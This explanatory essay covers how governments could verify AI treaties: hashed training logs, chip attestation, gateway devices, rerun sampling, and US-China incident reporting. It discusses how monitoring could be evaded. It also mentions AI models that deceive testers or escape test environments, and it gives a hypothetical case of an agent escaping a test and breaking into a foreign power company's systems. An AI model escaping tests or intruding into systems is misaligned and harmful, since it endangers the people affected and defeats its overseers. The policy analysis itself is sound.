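A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file using a public formula. One common type has 64 characters, whether the file contains a sentence or a trillion numbers. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to reconstruct a long file from its hash. A developer that hands over the hash of a training log has committed to that log without showing it. Someone who checks the log a year later can calculate its hash again and compare it with the original to see whether the developer has altered the log.

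The developer has to add a long random number to each short record before hashing it. Otherwise, an inspector who knew that a record was either "yes" or "no" could hash both words and see which hash matched.

The developer also needs to be able to prove that a segment belongs to the record without revealing the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a standard method called a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every segment, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 segments. To prove that one segment belongs to the record, the developer reveals that segment and about ten hashes, and the other 999 segments stay secret.

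At this stage the inspector learns only that a record exists and when the developer committed to it. The inspector could infer something about the pace of the work from the timing, though sending hashes on a fixed schedule would reduce this. The inspector has to trust the mathematics behind the hashes, which is probably the safest part of the procedure. But a hash proves only that the record has not changed since the developer committed to it, and the developer could just as easily have committed to a false record.

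### Recording what the chips did

Inspectors need some evidence from a source other than the developer. The most direct source would be the chips. Some chips can produce an attestation, a statement of what they have loaded or run, signed with a secret key. By checking the signature, an inspector can confirm, for example, that a chip loaded a model with a particular hash, without learning what is in the model.

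*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) points out that this requires trust in whoever designed and made the chip and in how they manage its keys. The sealed areas that run private code, known as confidential computing, also give limited protection against a sophisticated physical attack. Current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory, and these are the runs that a treaty would most need to check.

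Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already does so, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers these counters weak against a determined opponent. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's control software. A tamper-resistant meter would need further research.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes the Secure Gateway Device, a design from June 2026 that does not rely on the AI chips. The device would sit on the link between a data centre and the outside world, hash all traffic in both directions, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The developer would store the traffic. Someone who trained a forbidden model in the data centre would eventually want to send out its weights or its answers, and the declared work would not explain that traffic.

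The two sides do not have to trust the same processor. A passive splitter copies the light in the fibre that carries the hashes to the inspectors, so the developer can calculate the hashes independently and confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else. The device also removes variations in timing and formatting that could carry hidden messages.

The inspectors must still trust that no other connection leaves the building, so the facility needs physical monitoring. The device makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden job out, but does not directly stop the job. The design focuses on traffic from models answering customers, whereas a training run may send very little outside until it finishes. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, so governments could find out fairly cheaply whether it works.

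Power meters can help with compute accounting, the attempt to show that too little computing is left over for a forbidden run. They reveal almost nothing about the code, but they also provide weaker evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector with a perfectly reliable meter and an operator who controls how the chips run. The inspector sees only the total power, but the amount of computing done per unit of electricity can vary. If the declared work could plausibly have used anything from 80 to 100 per cent of the electricity, up to a fifth might have gone to something else. The meter also cannot confirm that the declared work ran at all.

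Some software is designed to recognise training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model in data centres whose operators cooperated. At that rate, the software would mislabel about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who want to fool it.

### Repeating parts of the run

Rerunning parts of the training provides much better evidence that the declared work took place. For each segment that the inspectors choose, the developer gives the trusted cluster the code, the data and a snapshot of the weights from the start of the segment. The cluster checks these against the earlier hashes, repeats the computation and compares the new weights with those the developer recorded at the end. The inspectors learn whether the weights match. They have to trust that the cluster runs the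 agreed check, and the developer has to trust that it doesn't leak the code, data or weights.

Suppose the developer divides its run into 1,000 segments, and the inspectors pick 100 at random after it has committed to all of them. If 30 segments are false, the chance that the inspectors miss every one is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (871/971) ≈ 0.04,

so they have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only three are false, the chance drops to about 27 per cent. To get it back up to 95 per cent, they would have to rerun about 630 segments.

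A 27 per cent chance of detection may still be enough to deter cheating. A developer that took the same risk every month would have about a 98 per cent chance of getting caught within a year. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) uses a condition from cryptography: cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 27 per cent, the loss would have to be almost four times the gain. That may be realistic for a company facing fines and a loss of chips. But a government that expected a lasting military advantage from a single secret run might accept the risk.

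Reruns also need a lot of computing power. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days, each of 1,000 segments would last just over two hours. A trusted cluster with 1,000 equally fast chips would take nine days to repeat one segment and almost two and a half years to repeat 100.

Shorter segments solve much of this problem, because the chance of detection depends on the number of checks and the share of segments that are false, not on the size of the run. *Fingerprinting* calculates that 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence. If the same run were divided into a million segments of about eight seconds each, the small cluster could repeat 3,200 of them in a month. But the developer would need to supply the weights from any of a million moments, either by storing far more snapshots or by doing extra work to recreate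 them.

Even if the developer is honest, a rerun may not match the original run exactly, because chips round numbers and small differences in the order of calculations can change the result. The cluster therefore has to tolerate some variation, which a dishonest developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to detect code and data designed to fool a rerun.

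Cankaya points out that a mismatch could come from a violation, but also from a random hardware error or a mistake in the checking software. If one honest segment in 1,000 fails by accident, inspectors would expect about three failures in 3,200 reruns. They would expect roughly the same number if there were no accidental failures and the developer had falsified 0.1 per cent of the run. The accidental error rate therefore has to be much lower than the rate of cheating the inspectors want to detect.

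Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on a series of further checks, each disclosing more than the last, which would continue until both sides can tell whether the cause was an error or malice. This is sensible, but an honest developer with a faulty chip might have to show records that the procedure was supposed to protect.

### What leaves the trusted cluster

The trusted cluster temporarily holds the developer's most valuable secrets, and designers disagree about where to put it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Cankaya would keep all confidential data, even if encrypted, at the monitored site. He would disconnect the checking machines from outside networks, repeat their calculations on different hardware and wipe their memory. Inspectors might find a neutral centre easier to trust, but a developer would be reluctant to send its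 weights there.

The inspectors may have secrets too. Harack's example is a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, which could itself contain dangerous information. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a partial solution, in which organisations inspect the code together and then run it on data they keep private from each other. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models of low or medium sensitivity. He would not rely on current confidential computing to keep out the United States or China, because its designers did not have such opponents in mind.

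The demonstration was easier because the parties could agree on code that everyone could read. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that a sealed area of a chip normally protects one user from the company that owns the machine. In an AI evaluation, the developer and the evaluator use the same machine and want protection from each other. If the developer's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it are both secret, neither side can read all the code that will run.

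The parties must also agree on what the machine should do, which encryption cannot settle, and on what happens when it makes a mistake. *Auditor in a box* separates this problem from that of securing the machine against a particular opponent. The parties need such an agreement whether METR is auditing a friendly company or two hostile states are checking each other. Companies and evaluators could therefore gain useful experience now, even with hardware that would not stop a foreign intelligence agency.

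A pass-or-fail result reveals one bit of information, but inspectors will often want to ask more questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes putting an AI auditor in a sealed area, where it can read private code and answer questions about it. The system limits the number of questions, and a mathematical analysis puts the maximum leak at about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers or about ten characters of ordinary text.

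The channel is too narrow to copy a large model in one session. But the limit applies to the amount of information, not its value to a competitor, so 80 well-chosen answers might be enough to work out which of several known training methods a developer uses. Over 1,000 sessions, the limit would rise to the equivalent of 10,000 characters. The AI auditor also has to understand the code and resist attempts to mislead it.

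Daley cites experiments that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He considers the method useful, but says the results do not show that a whole inspection system could protect its secrets from a hostile state.

### Tests that need human judgement

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs would remove much of the need for a trusted cluster. Researchers have produced them for running large language models and for some kinds of training. Cankaya treats them as a backup plan until they mature further.

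These methods work best when a computer can do the whole check. Matching two sets of weights is a suitable task, but judging whether a model is dangerous may require an expert or an experiment. Uppsala University (2026) contrasts this with chemical inspections, where inspectors can check whether a particular substance is present. AI inspectors have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and people may reasonably disagree about that.

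*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general zero-knowledge method can cover every check that depends on an outside source of answers. The paper gives the example of a company that claims to have a drug that passes certain laboratory tests but wants to keep the molecule secret. A potential buyer cannot order the tests without having the molecule. If the buyer never checks the results for that molecule, a dishonest company could invent them and otherwise behave exactly like an honest one, so the buyer must either learn the secret or risk accepting a false claim.

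The proof uses an outside source that gives random answers, so private versions of some practical tests may still be possible. Chiesa and colleagues also describe a workaround. If the laboratory or expert digitally signs each answer, a zero-knowledge proof can show that the signed answers support the conclusion. For example, a biologist could read a model's reply to a question about viruses, judge whether it would help someone make a weapon, and sign the judgement. The inspectors would learn only the verdict. But the biologist would see the reply, and both governments would have to trust the biologist to judge it honestly and keep it secret.

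Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that a model scored below an agreed limit and establishing that a model with that score is safe. Their methods address the first problem, so even if they are reliable, governments would still need good tests of safety.

### Four checks and six layers

Baker and colleagues' July 2025 working paper sets out what inspectors would have to establish for a rule on large-scale AI development:

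1. The declared models and their outputs came from the declared work.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as an acceptable test result.
3. The developer has accounted for the use of all known data centres.
4. Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that they could use to break the rule.

Reruns address the first check, tests in the trusted cluster address the second, and network taps and meters address the third. The fourth check needs other evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three based on hardware and three on people. In principle, each layer could cover all four checks if governments implemented it fully.

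| Layer | What it would provide | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what the chips ran | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side distrusts |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analogue sensors | An estimate of total compute, combined with reruns | Unsolved technical problems and a probable need for trusted clusters |
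| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Staff may lie without the interviewers noticing |
| National intelligence | Evidence from human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The layers based on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every hardware problem they identified, but expect states to be able to get around all three hardware layers until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially. They recommend pilot programmes and tests in which specialists try to defeat the equipment.

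Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. The plans for both taps and sensors involve trusted clusters, so a flaw in such a cluster could affect both. A small, loyal team could produce no whistleblower and also keep its secret from interviewers. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six were independent, at least one would catch it 98 per cent of the time. Shared failures would make the chance lower than that, though six layers are still better than one.

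### How long it might take

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They tried to make this estimate robust by assuming that developers could spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that training methods would improve quickly, and that treaties might cover even secret military uses. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers verification already possible on a limited scale for less sensitive work.

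Other estimates depend heavily on whether the system needs new chips. Ansari compared 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most necessary for treaties were also the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop meters inside chips, then four more years for enough data centres to install them. That makes five and a half to eight years. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, which would make chip production harder to control.

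Cankaya instead wants to add devices to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than a hundredth. These are targets for a design that he describes as a draft and asks specialists to check for mistakes. Scher and Thiergart likewise thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in less than two years and attach it to existing chips.

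Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Scher and Miles Brundage both contributed to Harack and colleagues' report, and Brundage also contributed to Baker and colleagues'. The estimates are informed judgements about systems nobody has built in full. A trial at one large data centre, with one well-funded team trying to cheat and another trying to steal the developer's secrets, would be more informative than another estimate.

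### Chips from the other side's suppliers

An attestation from an American company's chip will not reassure a Chinese inspector who suspects the company has helped American intelligence, and an American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. *If you can't trust then verify* reports that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms control talks. Each feared that the other's spies would tamper with the design, but felt safe enough relying on its own chips.

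The Secure Gateway Device and Cankaya's wider system follow from this experience. Each side would rely on simple devices from its own suppliers and compare results with the other. The powerful chips that repeat the training would not need to be trustworthy, because smaller devices would control what went in and out. A spy would have to corrupt several devices from different suppliers without making their results differ.

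This makes much of the checking depend on physical security. Cankaya's plan requires continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, as well as the cables, the outside perimeter and any suspicious radio or sound signals. Teams of inspectors from different backgrounds would also examine randomly selected equipment and watch each other. They would not see the code, but they would have to enter the building, so the host state would have to agree, as it would for an ordinary inspection. This would be particularly difficult for a military data centre.

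The inspectorate would also need to hire people who understand the equipment. Uppsala University puts the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Automated checks would reduce the number of specialists who see secrets, but people would still need to write the checks and investigate failures.

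### Sites that nobody declared

None of this equipment works in a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Scher and Thiergart think following the chips is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. Only a few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory and track them afterwards. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to start with governments' declarations and site visits.

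Small errors in the count could matter. If a country had a million advanced chips and the inspectors' total was off by 1 per cent, 10,000 chips could be missing. In the first example of compute accounting, that many chips could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a month. A covert project might also spread its chips across many places, which would make them harder to find.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes confidential hardware inventories modelled on the lists that nuclear plants submit for material accounting. They would include chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates their feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them. The obstacle is political rather than technical, since data-centre operators presumably know what equipment they own.

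### Why research is harder to check

Small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett (2025) that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took around 10^21 operations or less to develop. If someone hid an experiment of that size in the earlier run of 3.1 × 10^26 operations, it would take up about three of the million segments. A random sample of 3,200 segments would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any of them.

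A developer might not need to hide the experiment. It could declare the code truthfully and describe the job as routine engineering. The rerun would match because the chips had run the declared code. Inspectors could discover a violation only by examining the code and deciding whether the method counted as forbidden research. Scher deliberately leaves open what a treaty would forbid, but any definition would have to distinguish banned improvements from permitted maintenance and safety work. To apply it, inspectors would need to understand the developer's newest ideas, which are among its most valuable secrets.

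Scher's catalogue therefore relies heavily on people. Researchers could register controlled projects before starting them, and five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden work was under way. Inspectors could interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors may interview factory staff. Governments could also reward whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

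These methods have a reasonable chance of working because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. Scher puts the number at thousands or tens of thousands. He also expects a criminal ban to cut research effort to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, although he calls this speculative. Most companies and researchers would probably obey the law even if inspectors could not detect every violation. The remaining danger would come mainly from governments that protected their researchers from prosecution.

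Automation may make secret AI projects harder to expose. A project that uses AI systems as researchers needs fewer people who might reveal it, and its managers can easily copy the systems. But inspectors could monitor an AI researcher far more closely than most people would accept for a human one, provided they could find the computer it was running on.

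## Leaving inspection to each state

Machines that check records without revealing them are still mostly experimental. They would not be needed if each government inspected its own developers. Company records would stay in the country, and other governments would learn only whether the developers had followed the agreed rules. Developers would have to open their records only to a government that already has power over them, which removes much of the objection that inspection would expose company secrets. But it would be hard to convince a rival government that the results were true.

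### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) works out this design in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would develop minimum safety standards with national regulators and then certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that its regulator could enforce them.

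One possible set of standards would require licences for developers, for large data centres, and for each model above a compute threshold, such as 10^24 operations. Before training a model, a developer would tell its national regulator which methods, data and chips it planned to use. The regulator would need the technical ability to check that the run used those chips. Data centres with more than about 1,000 chips would account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models.

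The IAIO would see much less than the regulator. It would need the country's laws and evidence of how well the regulator enforced them. It might also keep a register of where AI chips were and who owned them, which is the smallest of the demands described earlier. A government without an expert regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect firms on its behalf. Some records would then reach the IAIO, but only with the home state's consent.

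The proposal covers only civilian AI, because Trager and colleagues expect military arms control to be slower and harder.

### Planes, ships and money laundering

Several international bodies already judge governments in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground planes. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign pilots' licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum.

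The International Maritime Organization audits governments' oversight of shipping, and other countries' ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that does not comply. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also assesses whether a country's laws work in practice, using 11 intended outcomes. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

For AI, certified states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort that each government would prefer to leave to another, but under this rule a government that failed to enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that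 the arrangement could unravel if a few large markets left.

The bans would be harder to enforce than the aviation rules, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a car's designers used a model from an uncertified country the way a port official can see which flag a ship is flying. The threat of a ban would also work much better on a small state than on the United States or China, the two countries a rival would most want to check.

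Aviation also has the advantage that no government gains anything when its planes crash. Trager and colleagues concede that the interests of powerful states diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which draws on trade and aviation treaties, also warns against simply copying existing institutions, because the risks of AI spread further and are harder to define.

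Even in aviation, a regulator can trust a national champion too much. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff. When a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the model the next day, the European Union a day later, and the FAA a day after that. Other governments could overrule the FAA's judgement because the crashes were public, but a developer that exceeded a training limit might leave no public evidence.

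### What national inspectors can do now

Certification would work only if national regulators had real powers, and neither of the two leading countries has a complete set.

China's regulators have more legal authority. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's interim rules on generative AI let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. The rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they probably don't cover a model that a company uses only in-house. They may not cover a model whose weights a company publishes for download without offering it as a service, either.

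A newer Chinese framework lists some of the dangers that worry American developers, including models that deceive their testers, escape test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is not binding. No Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator the continuing access during training that METR has at Anthropic by agreement.

China's regulators may also lack the expertise to use their powers. In an October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the economist Lizzi C. Lee and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin write that oversight is split among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other agencies. Many of the people with the most technical experience work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect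 its records. Officials have visited Chinese developers to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, but China has no specialised central body for AI safety.

The United States has such a body, but according to Lee and Hedlin, no federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but two federal bills, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord of September does not require companies to notify a regulator either. An executive order has set up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

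Lee and Hedlin also describe no federal right to inspect a developer routinely. They think the government's role in checking the companies' own tests remains unclear. Federal investigators can demand documents from a company they suspect of breaking some other law, but a treaty that relied on national inspectors would need those inspectors to examine companies they did not suspect.

Funding is also short. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one, so CAISI has about $250,000 for each American model. The comparison is slightly unfair because the British institute also tests American models, but it suggests that the US government would struggle to vouch for its own industry.

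Most other governments are no better prepared. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost no evaluation body has the power to act on its findings.

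Information tends to stay with whoever produced it. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share the results with a named authority. When a public authority does the assessment itself, no provision specifies that it take place before the model is released.

The survey measures what rules require rather than what officials do, and it leaves out defence and national security. Even so, its findings are a problem for a certification scheme. The scheme would need many of these governments to close their markets to uncertified states, but a strict IAIO would probably refuse to certify most of those same governments.

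### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China took a small step towards reporting on their own developers in May 2026, when they announced a new dialogue on AI safety, though they gave few details. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past talks on AI turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues.

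On 20 September, after a weekend of talks led for the United States by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Washington proposed that the United States and China notify each other of certain AI incidents affecting national security. Xi Jinping then visited the White House, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. They provide for a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The most obvious difference is that the American text uses President Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

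In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at the time that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Much of what officials have added since has no published text to support it.

| Reported agreement | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Statements by both governments, September |
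| A channel for AI incidents | Statements by both governments, September |
| Exchanging methods for testing models before release | Bessent's speech, 10 November |
| An action plan for a stable relationship in general | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, 19 November |
| Keeping humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's television interview after Shenzhen |

Bessent told an audience in New York that the US and China expected to share good practice in evaluating advanced models and in keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit either side to doing so, and he warned that their interests would not always coincide.

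Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US tightened its rules on renting AI chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's account of the meeting mentions an action plan on "strategic stability" between the two countries. The White House had not published its own when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks includes this. The understanding may be genuine, but other officials cannot hold either government to unpublished wording.

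VOA also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, although he told the summit in Shenzhen that "we have to watch it". An incident channel is compatible with his opposition to regulation because it regulates nobody, but an IAIO that could recommend closing markets to American AI is not. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

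It is unclear whether either side has used the channel yet. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Reporting what the government does not know

Lee and Hedlin raise a more basic problem. Neither government could pass on the necessary information, because neither currently receives it from its own leading developers.

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and gets into the computers of a Chinese power company. The developer notices on Monday, but no federal law specifically requires it to tell the government. On Wednesday the Chinese company finds the intruder, and the Chinese government uses the channel to ask for an explanation. The American official who answers may be hearing about the incident for the first time, and can't confirm that it was an accident or explain how to stop the agent. If the developer were Chinese and the power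 company American, Chinese officials would have more power to demand the developer's records, but might need several agencies and outside experts to interpret them.

Existing hotlines would not solve this. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that they fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience, and that American officials need a way to reach technically capable Chinese counterparts quickly. Even a faster line would be useful only if the people at each end had information to report.

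Lee and Hedlin therefore want each country to make domestic reforms first. They want the United States to make tests of frontier models compulsory and give outside auditors a clear mandate. A government agency or an industry body would choose and pay the auditors. China would have to connect the agencies that have legal authority with the people who understand the models. These reforms would help both countries even if the channel failed, so neither government has to wait for the other.

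A government's incident reports about its own companies are easier to check than its other reports on them, because the country that suffered the incident has its own evidence. If the United States reports that an AI agent entered ten Chinese servers and Chinese logs show that it entered forty, China knows that the report is wrong or incomplete. China would have no such logs to check an American report that a training run in Texas stayed under an agreed limit.

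### Why a rival might not believe the report

Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to inspecting lifts. He said that a notice saying the building's owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible as one from an outside inspector. Trager and colleagues quote him to explain why a state might want international inspectors at home, but the remark also applies to their main design, in which national regulators inspect firms.

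A government whose leading developer had broken a limit on training would have to choose between reporting the violation and keeping the advantage. Both Washington and Beijing treat leadership in AI as a national interest, so a rival would expect either government to be tempted to hide a violation. The rival would also have no easy way to tell whether a report of no violations was true. Even an honest regulator could miss a violation, which is quite likely on CAISI's present budget.

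The design also assumes that a company and its machines are in the same country. In the earlier example of four states, they were in different countries, so the two countries' regulators would have to share information, and some company records would cross a border. The regulators could minimize this by exchanging chip counts and total usage instead of code.

Trager and colleagues consider reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. This would probably help persuade those states to join. It would also give the countries that most need checking more influence over the people who check them.

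**Audits of the regulator** would reveal the fewest company secrets. Foreign auditors could read a regulator's inspection files, interview its staff and watch them at work, much as American inspectors read the files of Chinese accounting firms. They would soon notice a regulator that had no experts or never visited a data centre. They would be much less likely to catch a government that was helping a developer cheat, because the two could prepare a convincing file together. To rule that out, the auditors would have to see the developer's original records, which this design is supposed to keep within the country.

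**Joint inspections** are harder to fake. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends inspectors from each country to check the other's nuclear sites. The two countries had already begun opening sites to each other by then, so the agency is weaker evidence about what the United States and China would accept. For AI, foreign inspectors could count chips and read power meters, while only national inspectors looked at code and data. A rival would then have first-hand evidence of a site's size but would still have to trust the national inspectors about what the chips were computing.

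Technical checks could eventually fill some of that gap. A developer could give a foreign regulator the same cryptographic fingerprints it gives its own regulator, and a trusted cluster inside the country could send abroad only the results of its reruns. But the equipment is not ready, and it would not reveal a data centre that the government had helped to hide.

For the United States and China, joint chip counts combined with fingerprints seem more promising than certification alone. The design would lose some of its political appeal because it would require foreign inspectors on the premises, but they would not have to see any code. Audits would probably be enough for allies, who have less reason to suspect each other and can share intelligence.

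*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", a deliberately modest form of cooperation that requires very little trust. Sheehan expects self-interest to drive each side's safety decisions, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. The article argues that the two countries should aim to see more of each other's safety work instead of trying to trust each other. Chinese developers could publish much more of this work, since only five of the country's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

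The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described fits this approach well. A Chinese developer that receives an American test can run it on its own models and see whether it finds anything, whereas a Chinese official who receives only the result may have no way to check it.
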